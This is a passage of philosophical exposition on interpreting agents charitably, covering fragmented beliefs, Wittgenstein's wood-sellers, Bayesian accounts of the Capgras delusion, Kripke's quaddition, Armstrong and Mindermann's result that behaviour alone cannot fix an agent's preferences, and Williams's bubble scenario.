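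Causes of this sort are common between two people. In Davidson's example from *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), someone grows a beautiful flower so that a neighbour will come into the garden. The gardener's wish causes the neighbour's wish to see the flower, but it isn't the neighbour's reason for wanting to see it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if their mind has parts that are each largely rational and can affect one another without giving reasons. He doesn't think the parts have to be little people. In Carlos's case, the boundary lies between his new belief and the principle he normally follows of believing what all his evidence supports.

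Lewis's fragments and Davidson's parts let an interpreter attribute a contradiction and still find reason on each side of it. This may make contradictions too easy to attribute. Suppose somebody asks a man twenty times whether Nassau Street runs east to west, and he answers yes and no in no apparent order. An interpreter could give him one fragment that says yes and another that says no, and suppose that each was active whenever he gave the matching answer. Her account would fit all twenty answers, but she could have explained any of the 2<sup>20</sup> possible series (just over a million) in the same way, and it doesn't help her predict his next answer.

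Now suppose that he always says yes when he is driving and no when he is looking at a map. An interpreter who ties one fragment to driving and the other to maps has committed herself to one of the million possible series of answers, and can predict the twenty-first answer. She can also look for other evidence. The fragment that guides his driving should affect where he expects to see the sunset as he drives, and the division should have a history. Perhaps he learned the streets as a child and the map much later. If she shows him the map in the car, he should be embarrassed and change his mind, as Lewis did. The man who answers at random will show none of this, and the simplest conclusion is that he has no view about which way the street runs.

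Dividing an agent's beliefs into fragments doesn't get rid of irrationality, either. Carlos may be sensible within each fragment, but he is still at fault for keeping the evidence in one and the belief in the other.

### The wood-sellers

All these people reason as we do most of the time, and it is much harder to say whether there could be an agent who never did. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines people who pile timber in heaps of different heights and sell it at a price that depends only on the area each heap covers. They justify this by saying that of course you must pay more if you buy more timber. Suppose a heap is one metre high and covers two square metres. To show the sellers their mistake, a visitor spreads the logs out until the heap is half a metre high and covers four square metres. The sellers say that it is now a lot of wood and charge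 twice as much.

Wittgenstein says that we would presumably conclude that these people don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment. This conclusion is charitable because it replaces an astonishing mistake with an unfamiliar use of words. The evidence could also support attributing the mistake. If a family spread out its last few logs in December, felt sure they would last until spring, and was amazed to run out in two days, we should say that the family was wrong about how much wood it had.

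Barry Stroud argued in *Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity* (1965) that Wittgenstein's example of the wood-sellers seems intelligible only because he tells us so little about them. We need to know how they decide how many planks will build a house, whether they think a tree turns into more wood when it falls over, and why nobody gets rich by buying tall heaps and spreading them out. Some answers would make them more like us. Perhaps they regard the price as a kind of ground rent, or don't care about getting rich. Other answers would leave us with less and less idea of what they were doing, until it was no longer clear that they were selling anything. Stroud thinks people might have measured and counted differently, and that we can accept this without being able to describe in any detail what it would be like. David Cerbone, in *How to Do Things with Wood* (2000), doubts that the example ever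 gave us a coherent alternative to imagine.

Dennett once suggested that we could treat creatures on another planet as believers, and so as rational, if natural selection had shaped them. Stich replies that natural selection doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because it can favour a cautious habit that produces mostly false beliefs, as with the animal that ran from every rustle in the grass. His own example is rats, which learn to avoid an unusual taste even when radiation rather than the food made them ill.

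Stich thinks that a creature must be similar to us for us to attribute beliefs to it. On his view, we can describe the students' answers to the selection task as mistaken beliefs because we can imagine making the same mistakes, and only errors that we can't imagine making undermine the description. This fits the wood-sellers rather well, but it seems to make whether a creature has beliefs depend on who interprets it. A visitor whose people sold wood by area would have no trouble interpreting the wood-sellers. Henderson's rule depends less on what the interpreter is like, because she might learn to explain a mistake that she could never imagine making.

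In 1893, Frege considered a more extreme case, beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours, and said he would call this a hitherto unknown kind of madness. But it isn't easy to say what behavior would show that he had met such beings. An interpreter can attribute a few contradictory beliefs to someone whose word for "not" she already understands. The philosopher Graham Priest, for example, believes that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and false. Nobody has to reinterpret his English, because he never reports that it is both raining and not raining. If Frege's beings accepted both a sentence and its supposed denial on every subject, including the weather, the interpreter would have no evidence that the second sentence was a denial.

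## Delusions: strange evidence or faulty reasoning

Frege only imagined the beings he would have called mad, but doctors meet real people who reason sensibly about most things and hold one belief that nobody around them can accept. A person with the Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, often his wife or a parent, though he agrees that the impostor looks just like the original. Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe a British teacher who, after a car crash, came to believe that his wife had died in it and that the woman living with him was someone else. He successfully sued the other driver for the distress.

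In *Delusion*, Sullivan-Bissett (2024) defines delusions as beliefs formed on evidence that doesn't properly support them and resistant to evidence against them. On this definition, a delusion need not be false. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* discusses a patient who was certain for six years that their spouse was unfaithful, because of small changes in spending and routine. Parts of the belief later proved true, but the paper argues that it could still have been a delusion, because the patient had read far too much into minor clues.

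A patient with the Capgras delusion believes that someone close to him, such as his wife, has been replaced by an impostor. This is a hard case for charity because the error is startling, it concerns a person he knows very well, and he persists in it whatever relatives and doctors say. Quine would suspect a bad translation, but the patient speaks the interpreter's own language and seems to use "wife" as everyone else does.

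### The missing response to a familiar face

Some people can no longer recognise faces after brain damage, a condition called prosopagnosia. Some of them still sweat very slightly more when they see a face they used to know. Researchers detect this by passing a small current between two fingers, because sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better even if it stays in the ducts. The response comes from the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating and heartbeat without conscious effort.

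In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that the Capgras delusion might be the mirror image of prosopagnosia. The patient would recognise his wife's face but have no bodily response to it. Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997), in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, tested this on five patients with the delusion, five other psychiatric patients and five members of the public. Both comparison groups responded more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. The Capgras patients did respond to a repeated loud tone as the members of the public did, so their autonomic systems were working.

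Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, tested DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He said of his father, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor." In three sessions over six weeks, they showed him photographs of strangers mixed with photographs of his family and some celebrities. Each photograph was shown for two seconds, and they recorded his largest skin conductance response between one and five seconds after it appeared. They also tested six students. The table gives average responses in microsiemens.

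| | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|
| DS, first session | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DS, second session | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DS, third session | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Average of the six students | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Five of the six students responded significantly more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but DS did not respond significantly more to them in any session. He saw only 17 familiar photographs, and in the first session his average response was four times higher for familiar faces, so his results would be weak evidence on their own. But *Abductive inference and delusional belief* (Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton, 2010) counts four studies of Capgras patients that did not find the normal difference in response between familiar and unfamiliar faces. The condition is rare, and doctors mostly report it one case at a time, so even four studies cover few people.

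DS's parents said that he never took them for impostors on the telephone. *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses* describes a patient with the opposite pattern, H.L., who seemed to have the delusion about voices. H.L.'s autonomic responses were normal for faces but reduced for famous voices. The two cases suggest that what a patient believes depends closely on which response is impaired.

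### Normal reasoning from abnormal evidence

In 1974 the psychologist Brendan Maher described a delusion as "a hypothesis designed to explain unusual perceptual phenomena". He thought patients arrive at such hypotheses by the same kind of reasoning that scientists and everyone else use, and that only their experiences are abnormal. Philosophers and psychologists call this a one-factor account. *Is the Impostor Hypothesis Really So Preposterous* defends it for the Capgras delusion.

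If Maher is right, an interpreter can be as charitable about the patient's reasoning as she was about the father who thought the seaside museum was closed, because both have misleading evidence. Davidson's principle allows for errors that can be explained, and the interpreter can then explain the patient's error without finding any fault in how the patient thinks.

Coltheart and colleagues accept much of this but object to the word "experience". People aren't normally aware of their autonomic responses, so a man would not notice that he lacked the usual response to his wife. They think his brain detects the discrepancy and explains it unconsciously, and the first thing he is aware of is the belief that this woman is not his wife. *On abductive inference and delusional belief* replies that the patient's experience still helps explain the delusion. If Maher is right, the patient can in principle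 tell an interpreter what struck him as odd. But on Coltheart and colleagues' account, he was never aware of his original evidence, so any reasons he gives are ones he found later.

The main argument against the one-factor account is that some people lack the response but have no delusion. In 1995 Daniel Tranel, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio reported that patients with damage to the ventromedial (lower middle) part of the frontal lobes don't respond more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Tranel later told Coltheart and colleagues that these patients still identify their spouses and other relatives correctly. Similarly, many people with a paralysed left arm know that the arm is theirs, while a few insist that it belongs to someone else.

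Coltheart and colleagues conclude that a delusion requires two faults. The first produces the strange evidence and determines what the delusion is about. The second impairs the patient's ability to evaluate beliefs and is the same in every delusion. They suspect this second fault involves damage towards the side of the right frontal lobe.

A defender of Maher can answer that skin conductance is a crude measure. Two men may both fail to sweat at the sight of their wives, though only one finds his wife eerily unfamiliar. The argument from the frontal patients would then compare people who had different experiences. But the defender needs evidence of this difference other than the delusion itself, or the account will fit any patient.

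The frontal patients also raise a problem for the principle of humanity, because it is unclear what counts as the deluded patient's circumstances. If only the missing response counts, most people in his circumstances might still recognise their wives, and the principle would count against attributing the delusion. If the second fault counts too, the principle permits the attribution, but only because the interpreter has included the patient's bad reasoning in his circumstances. She could justify attributing any belief that way.

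### Weighing the impostor against the wife

Coltheart and colleagues use Bayesian arithmetic, as in the missing bus example, to work out where the patient's reasoning goes wrong. They consider a man who has just lost his response to familiar faces and sees his wife at home. The two hypotheses are that she is his wife and that she is a stranger who looks like his wife.

Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.01 that she is a stranger and 0.99 that she is his wife. The lack of a response has a probability of 0.999 if she is a stranger and 0.001 if she is his wife. Multiplying each credence by the corresponding probability gives 0.00999 for the stranger and 0.00099 for the wife. Dividing the first result by the sum of the two gives him a new credence of 0.91 that she is a stranger. The stranger hypothesis was implausible to begin with, but it becomes the more probable one because it explains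 the evidence so much better. Coltheart and colleagues say that the man has so far made no mistake.

He then learns that his friends say she is his wife, that her ring has his wife's initials inside it, and that she knows things about his past that only his wife could know. To illustrate, Coltheart and colleagues give such evidence a probability of 0.9 if she is his wife and 0.01 if she is a stranger. Starting from 0.91, his credence that she is a stranger should now fall to about 0.10. Even if it had risen to 0.99, one such piece of evidence would lower it to 0.52, and a second, independent piece to about 0.01.

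On this account, the frontal patients also believe at first that they are looking at a stranger, but they soon change their minds. The Capgras patient instead explains away the new evidence, often by describing nonexistent differences between the real person and the supposed stranger. A man who is nearly sure that his wife is a stranger should not expect to find the right initials in her ring, but he should accept that they are there once he has seen them.

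If the second fault stopped people from revising beliefs altogether, they would have delusions about everything. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that it only weakens this ability. Even a weak ability can deal with most odd ideas, because they soon pass, but the patient's response to his wife is missing every time he sees her. As evidence, they cite a woman whose stroke had paralysed her left arm, and who believed that the arm was her mother's. When doctors ran ice water into her left ear, which activates parts of the right side of the brain, she agreed that the arm was her own, but two hours later the delusion was back.

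### How likely is an impostor?

McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, objects that a credence of 0.01 is astonishingly high. A man who thought he had this chance of finding an impostor each day when he came home would expect to find more than three a year. McKay tries 0.00027, or about one impostor every ten years, which is still generous. With everything else unchanged, the man's credence that the woman is a stranger rises only to 0.21, so he should go on believing that she is his wife.

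McKay therefore puts the second fault earlier. He thinks Capgras patients give too much weight to how well a hypothesis explains the evidence and too little to how plausible it was beforehand. On his scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is a perfect Bayesian, a bias of 0.02 is enough to restore the delusion.

| Version | Starting credence in a stranger | Reasoning | Credence after the missing response |
|---|---|---|---|
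| Coltheart and colleagues | 0.01 | Bayesian | 0.91 |
| McKay's lower starting credence | 0.00027 | Bayesian | 0.21 |
| McKay's account of the delusion | 0.00027 | Slightly biased towards good explanations | 0.91 |

The calculation depends on a second guess that is also generous. If the man has a probability of 0.001 of not responding to his real wife, he should expect this to happen about once every three years. If we reduce that to once in thirty years, his credence that she is a stranger is about 0.75, even with McKay's starting credence. The result depends on which is rarer, a perfect double taking a wife's place or a husband's brain ceasing to respond to her. Doctors have recorded cases of brains failing in this way, so a well-informed person should suspect his own brain. Someone who has never heard of such injuries may reasonably be less sure, but only until a doctor tells him about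 his. If he then thinks that his injury gives him an even chance of not responding to his wife, his credence that she is a stranger should be only about 0.02, even starting from 0.01.

McKay also questions the order of events. If a patient already had the second fault when he lost his response to faces, he would be unable to revise his beliefs and so would never come to believe in the impostor. The second fault would have to arise after he adopted the belief but before anyone talked him out of it. This objection is serious if the patient cannot revise his beliefs at all, but less so if his ability to revise them is only weakened, as Coltheart and colleagues describe.

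McKay's other argument is less convincing. He doubts that the frontal patients would give up a belief in an impostor once they had formed it, because the response is still missing when their friends start to contradict them. With the figures that Coltheart and colleagues use, the stranger hypothesis explains the missing response and the new evidence together about 11 times better than the wife hypothesis. But it started out 99 times less probable, so it is still the less probable of the two. It would become more probable only if the man counted the missing response as fresh evidence every time he saw his wife, but each repetition shows only that nothing has changed.

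On McKay's account, the frontal patients need never have believed in impostors, which is an advantage because Coltheart and colleagues admit that nobody has evidence that they did. *What is Capgras delusion* (2022) also places the second fault between having the idea and believing it. On this account, a weak response to something familiar prompts the idea of a replacement, and only someone with impaired evaluation of hypotheses comes to believe it. In *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities*, Parrott proposes a further abnormality: people with the delusion regard more things as possible, given what they know, than other people do. Most husbands would never consider the impostor hypothesis when their wives came home, so they would not assign it even a low credence.

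All these versions require an interpreter to attribute a limited fault in reasoning. She can describe the fault, predict when it should appear, and look for damage that might cause it. Thagard and Nisbett demand roughly this before anyone calls a person irrational.

### Looking for the second fault

A fault in evaluating beliefs should also affect how patients reason about other things. In 1988 Huq, Garety and Hemsley drew beads from one of two hidden jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 yellow and the other with the colours reversed, and asked people which jar the beads came from. Those with delusions asked for fewer beads than others, and nearly half decided after one. McKay points out that a person who decides at once may be reasoning quite well and simply not care to wait, because if the jars were equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85 per cent likely. To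 detect the bias McKay proposes, an experimenter should tell people that one jar is much more likely than the other and see whether they ignore this.

It is also unclear whether a single fault in reasoning underlies delusions. In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether the reasoning biases that accompany psychosis share underlying causes or are independent. They studied 75 people who had recently been in hospital with acute psychosis. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* finds that many proposed causes, including poor learning, anxiety and low self-esteem, are associated with delusions, but that no model's causal claims are fully supported. The gap is clearest for models, such as the two-factor account, in which a deficit or a stable bias keeps the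 delusion going.

The first factor is more widely accepted. *Using machine learning to predict persecutory beliefs* reports that 53 models of how delusions arise all include an attempt to explain some anomalous experience. But it also reports a growing debate about whether odd perceptions such as hallucinations come before delusions, and some studies suggest that the delusions come first. If so, that would count against both Maher and the two-factor account as general theories, since both begin with the anomaly. It would threaten their explanation of the Capgras delusion less, because that explanation can appeal to a bodily response that researchers have measured.

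### Whether the patient's words keep their meaning

The philosopher John Campbell thinks all these accounts assume too much about what the patient believes. In *Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion* (2001), he argues that feeling no warmth towards a woman falls far short of thinking that she is not the woman one married. He also asks what shows that the patient still uses "my wife" with its usual meaning. We normally check whether someone is the person we remember by asking what she remembers, or finding out where she has been since we last saw her. Understanding the claim that this is the same woman involves knowing that the answers are relevant to it. If the patient treats none of them as relevant, it is hard to say what he is claiming.

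This is close to Davidson's view that an interpreter can't attribute definite beliefs to someone who departs too far from reason. Campbell proposes that the delusion works like the propositions Wittgenstein discussed in *On Certainty*, such as that the earth existed long before we were born. We don't test these propositions, because we rely on them when we test everything else. If a patient held the impostor belief in this way, his failure to check it would no longer be surprising. A charitable interpreter would then look for the framework within which he reasons, much as Winch asked anthropologists to do with the Azande.

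Thornton, in *Why the idea of framework propositions cannot contribute to an understanding*, replies that framework propositions help give our inquiries their sense, and so cannot help us understand delusions. History and geology depend on the proposition that the earth is very old, but it is hard to see what inquiry depends on the proposition that one particular woman is an impostor.

Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie answered Campbell in 2004. They argue that a person can still mean what everyone else means even if he fails to apply the usual checks in one case. They also suggest that the patient's experience may already present the woman as someone else, and that he accepts it as people generally accept what they see. He would then not need to invent the impostor to explain a loss of warmth.

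DS's answers support them. When the researchers asked why the man was pretending to be his father, DS said that this was what surprised him, and suggested that his real father might be paying the man to look after him. He knew that impostors need motives and that fathers care for their sons. His father then tried a trick. He walked in one day and announced that he was the real father and had sent the impostor to China. When asked later who had brought him to the laboratory, DS said that his father had, and that the other man had gone back to China. A week later he thought the impostor had returned. Someone who no longer meant "father" by "father" would have had no reason to be satisfied by this story.

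On this view, charity requires that the patient's other uses of the word make enough sense, and one group of bad judgements can't make the word meaningless. Patients' false reports of small differences in appearance also support this view, because the patients still treat a person's appearance as evidence of who she is, although they get the evidence wrong.

Some philosophers accept that the patient's words keep their meaning but deny that he believes what he says. They suggest that he is imagining that his wife has gone, or believes only that it is as if she had. Their main reason is that many patients live peacefully with the supposed impostor and never look for the missing person. But Ellis and Lewis note that some patients have been prepared to kill the impostor. And DS's calm makes sense given his own explanation that his father hired the man as a carer, which would give him no reason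 to call the police.

Lisa Bortolotti gives a more general answer in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). She accepts that delusions often fit badly with a person's other beliefs, resist evidence and fail to guide action. But she argues that they can still be beliefs, because ordinary beliefs, such as superstitions and prejudices, often fail in the same ways. For example, in 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Each side rated the study it agreed with more highly and reported becoming more convinced of its view.

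If Bortolotti is right, charity can't require an interpreter to find each belief rational, or even to refuse to attribute a belief whenever the agent handles evidence badly. Dennett's strict version is then false, and Davidson's holds only as a claim about an agent's beliefs as a whole. But her comparison with ordinary prejudice works best when an agent fails in only one way. The supporter of capital punishment ignores some evidence, yet he votes and argues as his belief would lead us to expect. DS passes a similar test, and easily satisfies Cherniak's requirement that an agent make some of the appropriate inferences from its beliefs. If a patient said that his wife was an impostor, but drew no conclusion from it, gave no reason for it and treated her as before, the comparison would do little to help an interpreter decide whether he believed it.

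## When several interpretations fit equally well

If a patient calls his wife an impostor but treats her as before, an interpreter who keeps asking him questions may eventually learn whether he believes it. But two interpretations can also fit everything an agent has done and would do in any situation, and then the interpreter cannot decide between them by asking more questions.

Quine thought that even the simplest words can be translated in several ways that fit equally well. The linguist who translated "Gavagai" as "rabbit" could have chosen "undetached part of a rabbit", since nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at part of one. She might point at the ears and then at the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, that seems to show that he means the whole animal. But she could also translate his words for "is the same as" as "belongs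 to the same rabbit as", and then "yes" would be the right answer even if he meant the parts. According to *Reply to Bernard Williams Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Quine even denied that there is a fact about whether "Tabitha" refers to his cat or to the whole cosmos minus the cat.

The odd reading of "Tabitha" works if the interpreter adjusts the other words to match. If "Tabitha" refers to the cosmos minus the cat, then "is asleep" must apply to anything that is the cosmos minus a sleeping thing. "Tabitha is asleep" is then true exactly when the cat is asleep. Davidson claimed he could reduce the indeterminacy by applying charity more widely than Quine did. The same article objects that charity only guides translation into the interpreter's own language. Charity can't help with Tabitha, because both readings make the same sentences true. For the same reason, the choice between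 them doesn't affect whether anyone is mistaken. A man who says that Tabitha is asleep while she is out hunting is wrong on either reading.

### A wrong sum or a different function

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke described a case in which the choice does make a difference. He invented an operation, quaddition, that gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Suppose a calculator that has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 displays 5 when someone enters 68 + 57. Its earlier answers all fit both addition and quaddition, but this one is a mistake if the machine is adding, since the sum is 125, and correct if it is quadding.

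More tests would not settle the matter. Any machine wears out after finitely many sums, and infinitely many operations agree with addition on those sums and differ from it elsewhere. We can't say that the machine performs whichever operation matches all its outputs, because then it could never malfunction, and real machines malfunction when wires melt or gears slip. Kripke concludes that whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. This distinguishes a broken adder from a working quadder, but it relies on what the designer meant by "add", and Kripke's puzzle applies to what she meant too.

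In his postscripts to "Radical Interpretation", Lewis interprets a machine by looking at others of its kind. His example is the Texas Instruments 58C, a mass-produced calculator. A physical state of the 58C counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. If a defect changes what that state does in one calculator, we still say that the number is in register 17. Similarly, if thousands of calculators of the same model display 125 for 68 + 57, one that displays 5 is a broken adder.

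But a whole kind can share a fault. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's new Pentium processors made small errors in division. They gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the answer is about 1.33382. Nobody concluded that the processors were correctly performing an operation slightly different from division. Lewis could compare them with a wider kind, such as processors in general. But he admits that it may be unclear which kind to compare an individual with, and that this adds further indeterminacy.

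### Goals and how well an agent pursues them

A similar problem arises when an observer tries to work out what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied it for computer programs that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They describe an agent by two things:

- A **reward function** assigns each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how good that action is by the agent's own standards.
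- A **planner** is a rule that takes a reward function and yields a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation.

The planner covers everything that affects how well the agent pursues his goals, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. The man who drank petrol might have a reward function that favours gin and a planner that includes the false belief that the petrol is gin, or a reward function that favours petrol and a planner with no errors.

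Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goals.

Suppose an office drinks machine has two buttons, and Felix always presses tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. The table gives three accounts of his behaviour, with the reward for each choice.

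| Account of Felix | Tea, morning | Coffee, morning | Tea, afternoon | Coffee, afternoon | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Contrary | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, whatever the rewards |

All three accounts predict exactly what Felix does. But if he is rational, he never makes a mistake; if he is contrary, he makes one every time he has a drink; and if he has no preferences, he has no goals to fail at.

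Watching Felix for longer won't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never arise. Asking him won't help either, because his answer is another action that the policy covers. A contrary Felix who wanted people to know that he hated tea would tell them he loved it.

This matters to anyone who wants to help Felix. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, there is a reward function on which her choice makes him lose at least half of the most he could lose. If she knows only his behaviour, she can't rule that reward function out.

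### Why the simplest account doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the contrary account of Felix isn't needlessly complicated, even though it looks that way. They measure an account's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for everything Felix would ever do is a million characters long. Applying the planner to the reward function yields this policy, so any account of him must contain enough information to reproduce it and can't be much shorter than the program. The three accounts in the table are only slightly longer. The rational account adds a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The contrary account adds the same line and a couple of minus signs, and the account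 without preferences adds an instruction to ignore rewards. All three are about as simple as an account of Felix can be.

A believable account of a person will probably be longer, because it has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A program that predicts their offers has to include this effect, but a believable account also has to specify what the chocolate was really worth to them. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that believable accounts are more complex, because nobody has an exact definition of one.

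Their other result about simplicity does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose we take a believable account of Felix, change the sign of every reward, and have the planner act on the opposite of whatever rewards it is given. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. On this reversed account, Felix hates nearly everything he pursues, and his occasional slips are the only choices that benefit him. Even if the believable account were the simplest of all, simplicity would give us little reason to prefer it to the reversed one.

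The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the believable account took one character and every other account took millions. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Excluding them seems fair, because the designer would already have to know which account was believable. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone.

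### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. She might assume that people usually choose what is better for them, or that a man who presses a button and then swears has made a mistake. Baker and colleagues made such an assumption when they supposed that the hungry student usually takes the best available step towards lunch. Because people often agree about when others are being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

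This partly supports Davidson's claim that charity is not optional. The theorem shows that an interpreter has to assume something about how agents pursue their goals, but not that she has to assume they pursue them well. She could also infer goals from behaviour by assuming that everyone works against his own interests, and to reject that assumption she needs some further reason, such as a view about what it is to have a goal.

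The interpreter may also be able to look inside the agent. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which he can beat only if he has the two missing tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the tens. If Bob is bluffing, she is right about his hand under the first interpretation and wrong under the second.

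If Alice is a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer must know what the variables in the code stand for, and working that out is another problem of interpretation. Internal evidence about language models raises the same problem. If Alice is human, she will probably show what she wants when she plays a hand knowing Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that anyone who judges what she wants from such a hand is already making many normative assumptions.

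### The man who believes in a bubble

An interpreter might assume that an agent is consistent, learns from evidence and chooses what he expects to be best. This assumption rules out the contrary Felix, but it still allows some very strange interpretations, as Robert Williams shows in *Representational Scepticism* (J. R. G. Williams 2016). Williams, who also revised Lewis's principle of charity, developed the argument from a brief sketch by Lewis.

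Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up, and he catches them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes that hitting the seesaw will get him the money. But he might instead believe that the world is normal only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, with only void beyond it. He might want to be rich in a world like that and not care what happens to him in a normal one.

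Some rough figures show why both explanations work. Suppose Karl has a credence of 0.99 that the world is normal. In a normal world he values riches at 10 and poverty at 0, and in a bubble world he values every outcome at 5. Hitting the seesaw will make him rich, so it has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5, or 9.95, while leaving it alone has an expected value of 0.05. If we swap the two kinds of world, so that he has a credence of 0.99 that he is in a bubble world, values riches at 10 and poverty at 0 there, and values every outcome in a normal world at 5, the expected values are the same.

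An interpreter can make the same exchange for every choice Karl could face. A normal world and its bubble twin are identical in everything that Karl perceives or acts on, so new evidence never favours one over the other. The bubble's minimum size depends on what counts as his evidence and his actions. It may end at the walls if he is in a windowless room, but it may have to include the stars if he can see them. If his evidence is only his own sensations, and his actions are only his efforts to move, the bubble contains nothing but Karl.

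The argument depends on a theory of rational choice. Williams finds that Lewis's original version works on Richard Jeffrey's theory but fails on the one Lewis preferred. He then describes more general versions that avoid this difficulty.

Williams's own solution, in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent and his choices to suit his beliefs and desires. A man who believes in the bubble can be perfectly rational in this sense. Substantive rationality requires an agent to respond to good reasons, and Karl has no good reason to think that the world stops a few hundred miles away, since everywhere he has been, it continued further on. The interpretation that makes Karl most rational in both respects therefore gives him ordinary beliefs about distant places.

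This works, but it makes what Karl believes depend partly on what it is reasonable to believe. An interpretationist who hoped to explain belief by behaviour and physical facts alone will find that hard to accept. Armstrong and Mindermann would expect this dependence, because they compare their result with Hume's view that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is.

### Breaking ties without making people perfect

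*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) defends Lewis's theory, which handles ties in a similar way but expects less of the agent. On Elliott's reading, the theory has two sorts of principle. Principles of fit connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour, including what the agent would do if his evidence were different, so a man can fear clowns even if he never meets one. Principles of humanity (a broader set than Grandy's single principle) favour some beliefs and desires over others, mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. For example, they count against interpreting someone as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud, which Lewis treats as unintelligible.

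The principles of fit exclude the contrary Felix, because a state that always made him avoid tea would not be a desire for tea. They allow the belief in a bubble, and an account on which Felix always wants exactly what he gets, even when he presses the wrong button and swears, so the principles of humanity have to exclude both.

Elliott argues that many philosophers have misread Lewis as telling interpreters to make people as rational as possible. Lewis's standard was what he called "near-enough rationality", which he based on our everyday understanding of people, including the knowledge that they make mistakes. An interpreter who wants to make the students who bet on the longer sequence of coloured dice rolls as reasonable as possible has some reason to look for an unusual desire that would justify the bet. On Lewis's theory, she can say that they made a mistake, because mistakes are normal.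 His theory seems better for finding errors, though it is less precise. Elliott accepts that our everyday understanding offers little definite guidance about unusual cases.

Elliott also considers an interpretation that Williams had discussed, on which an agent is always certain that the action she takes is the only one open to her. Any desires would then fit her behaviour, as they would if she had the planner that ignores rewards. Elliott replies that nobody who started with reasonable beliefs and revised them sensibly over a normal life would end up so certain. He adds that Williams cannot easily give this reply, because Williams's theory has to determine an agent's options before her beliefs.

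Elliott stresses that for Lewis, beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour, and that the role they typically play in the agent's kind determines what they are. Lewis says in the postscripts that Karl might believe himself a fool, because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in other people, even if the interpretation that best fits Karl alone would not attribute the belief to him. This settles some cases that one person's behaviour leaves open, but not the bubble, because an interpreter could attribute the same strange belief to everybody.

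### Which ties matter

Some ties between interpretations are harmless. Elliott explains that, for Lewis, we use the contents of beliefs to keep track of inner states much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees Celsius agrees with one that reads 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more real than the other. Similarly, doubling all an agent's rewards leaves his best choice unchanged, and Armstrong and Mindermann see no problem with this because his preferences also stay in the same order. Choosing between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as a translation is harmless too, as long as the interpreter adjusts the rest of the language to match.

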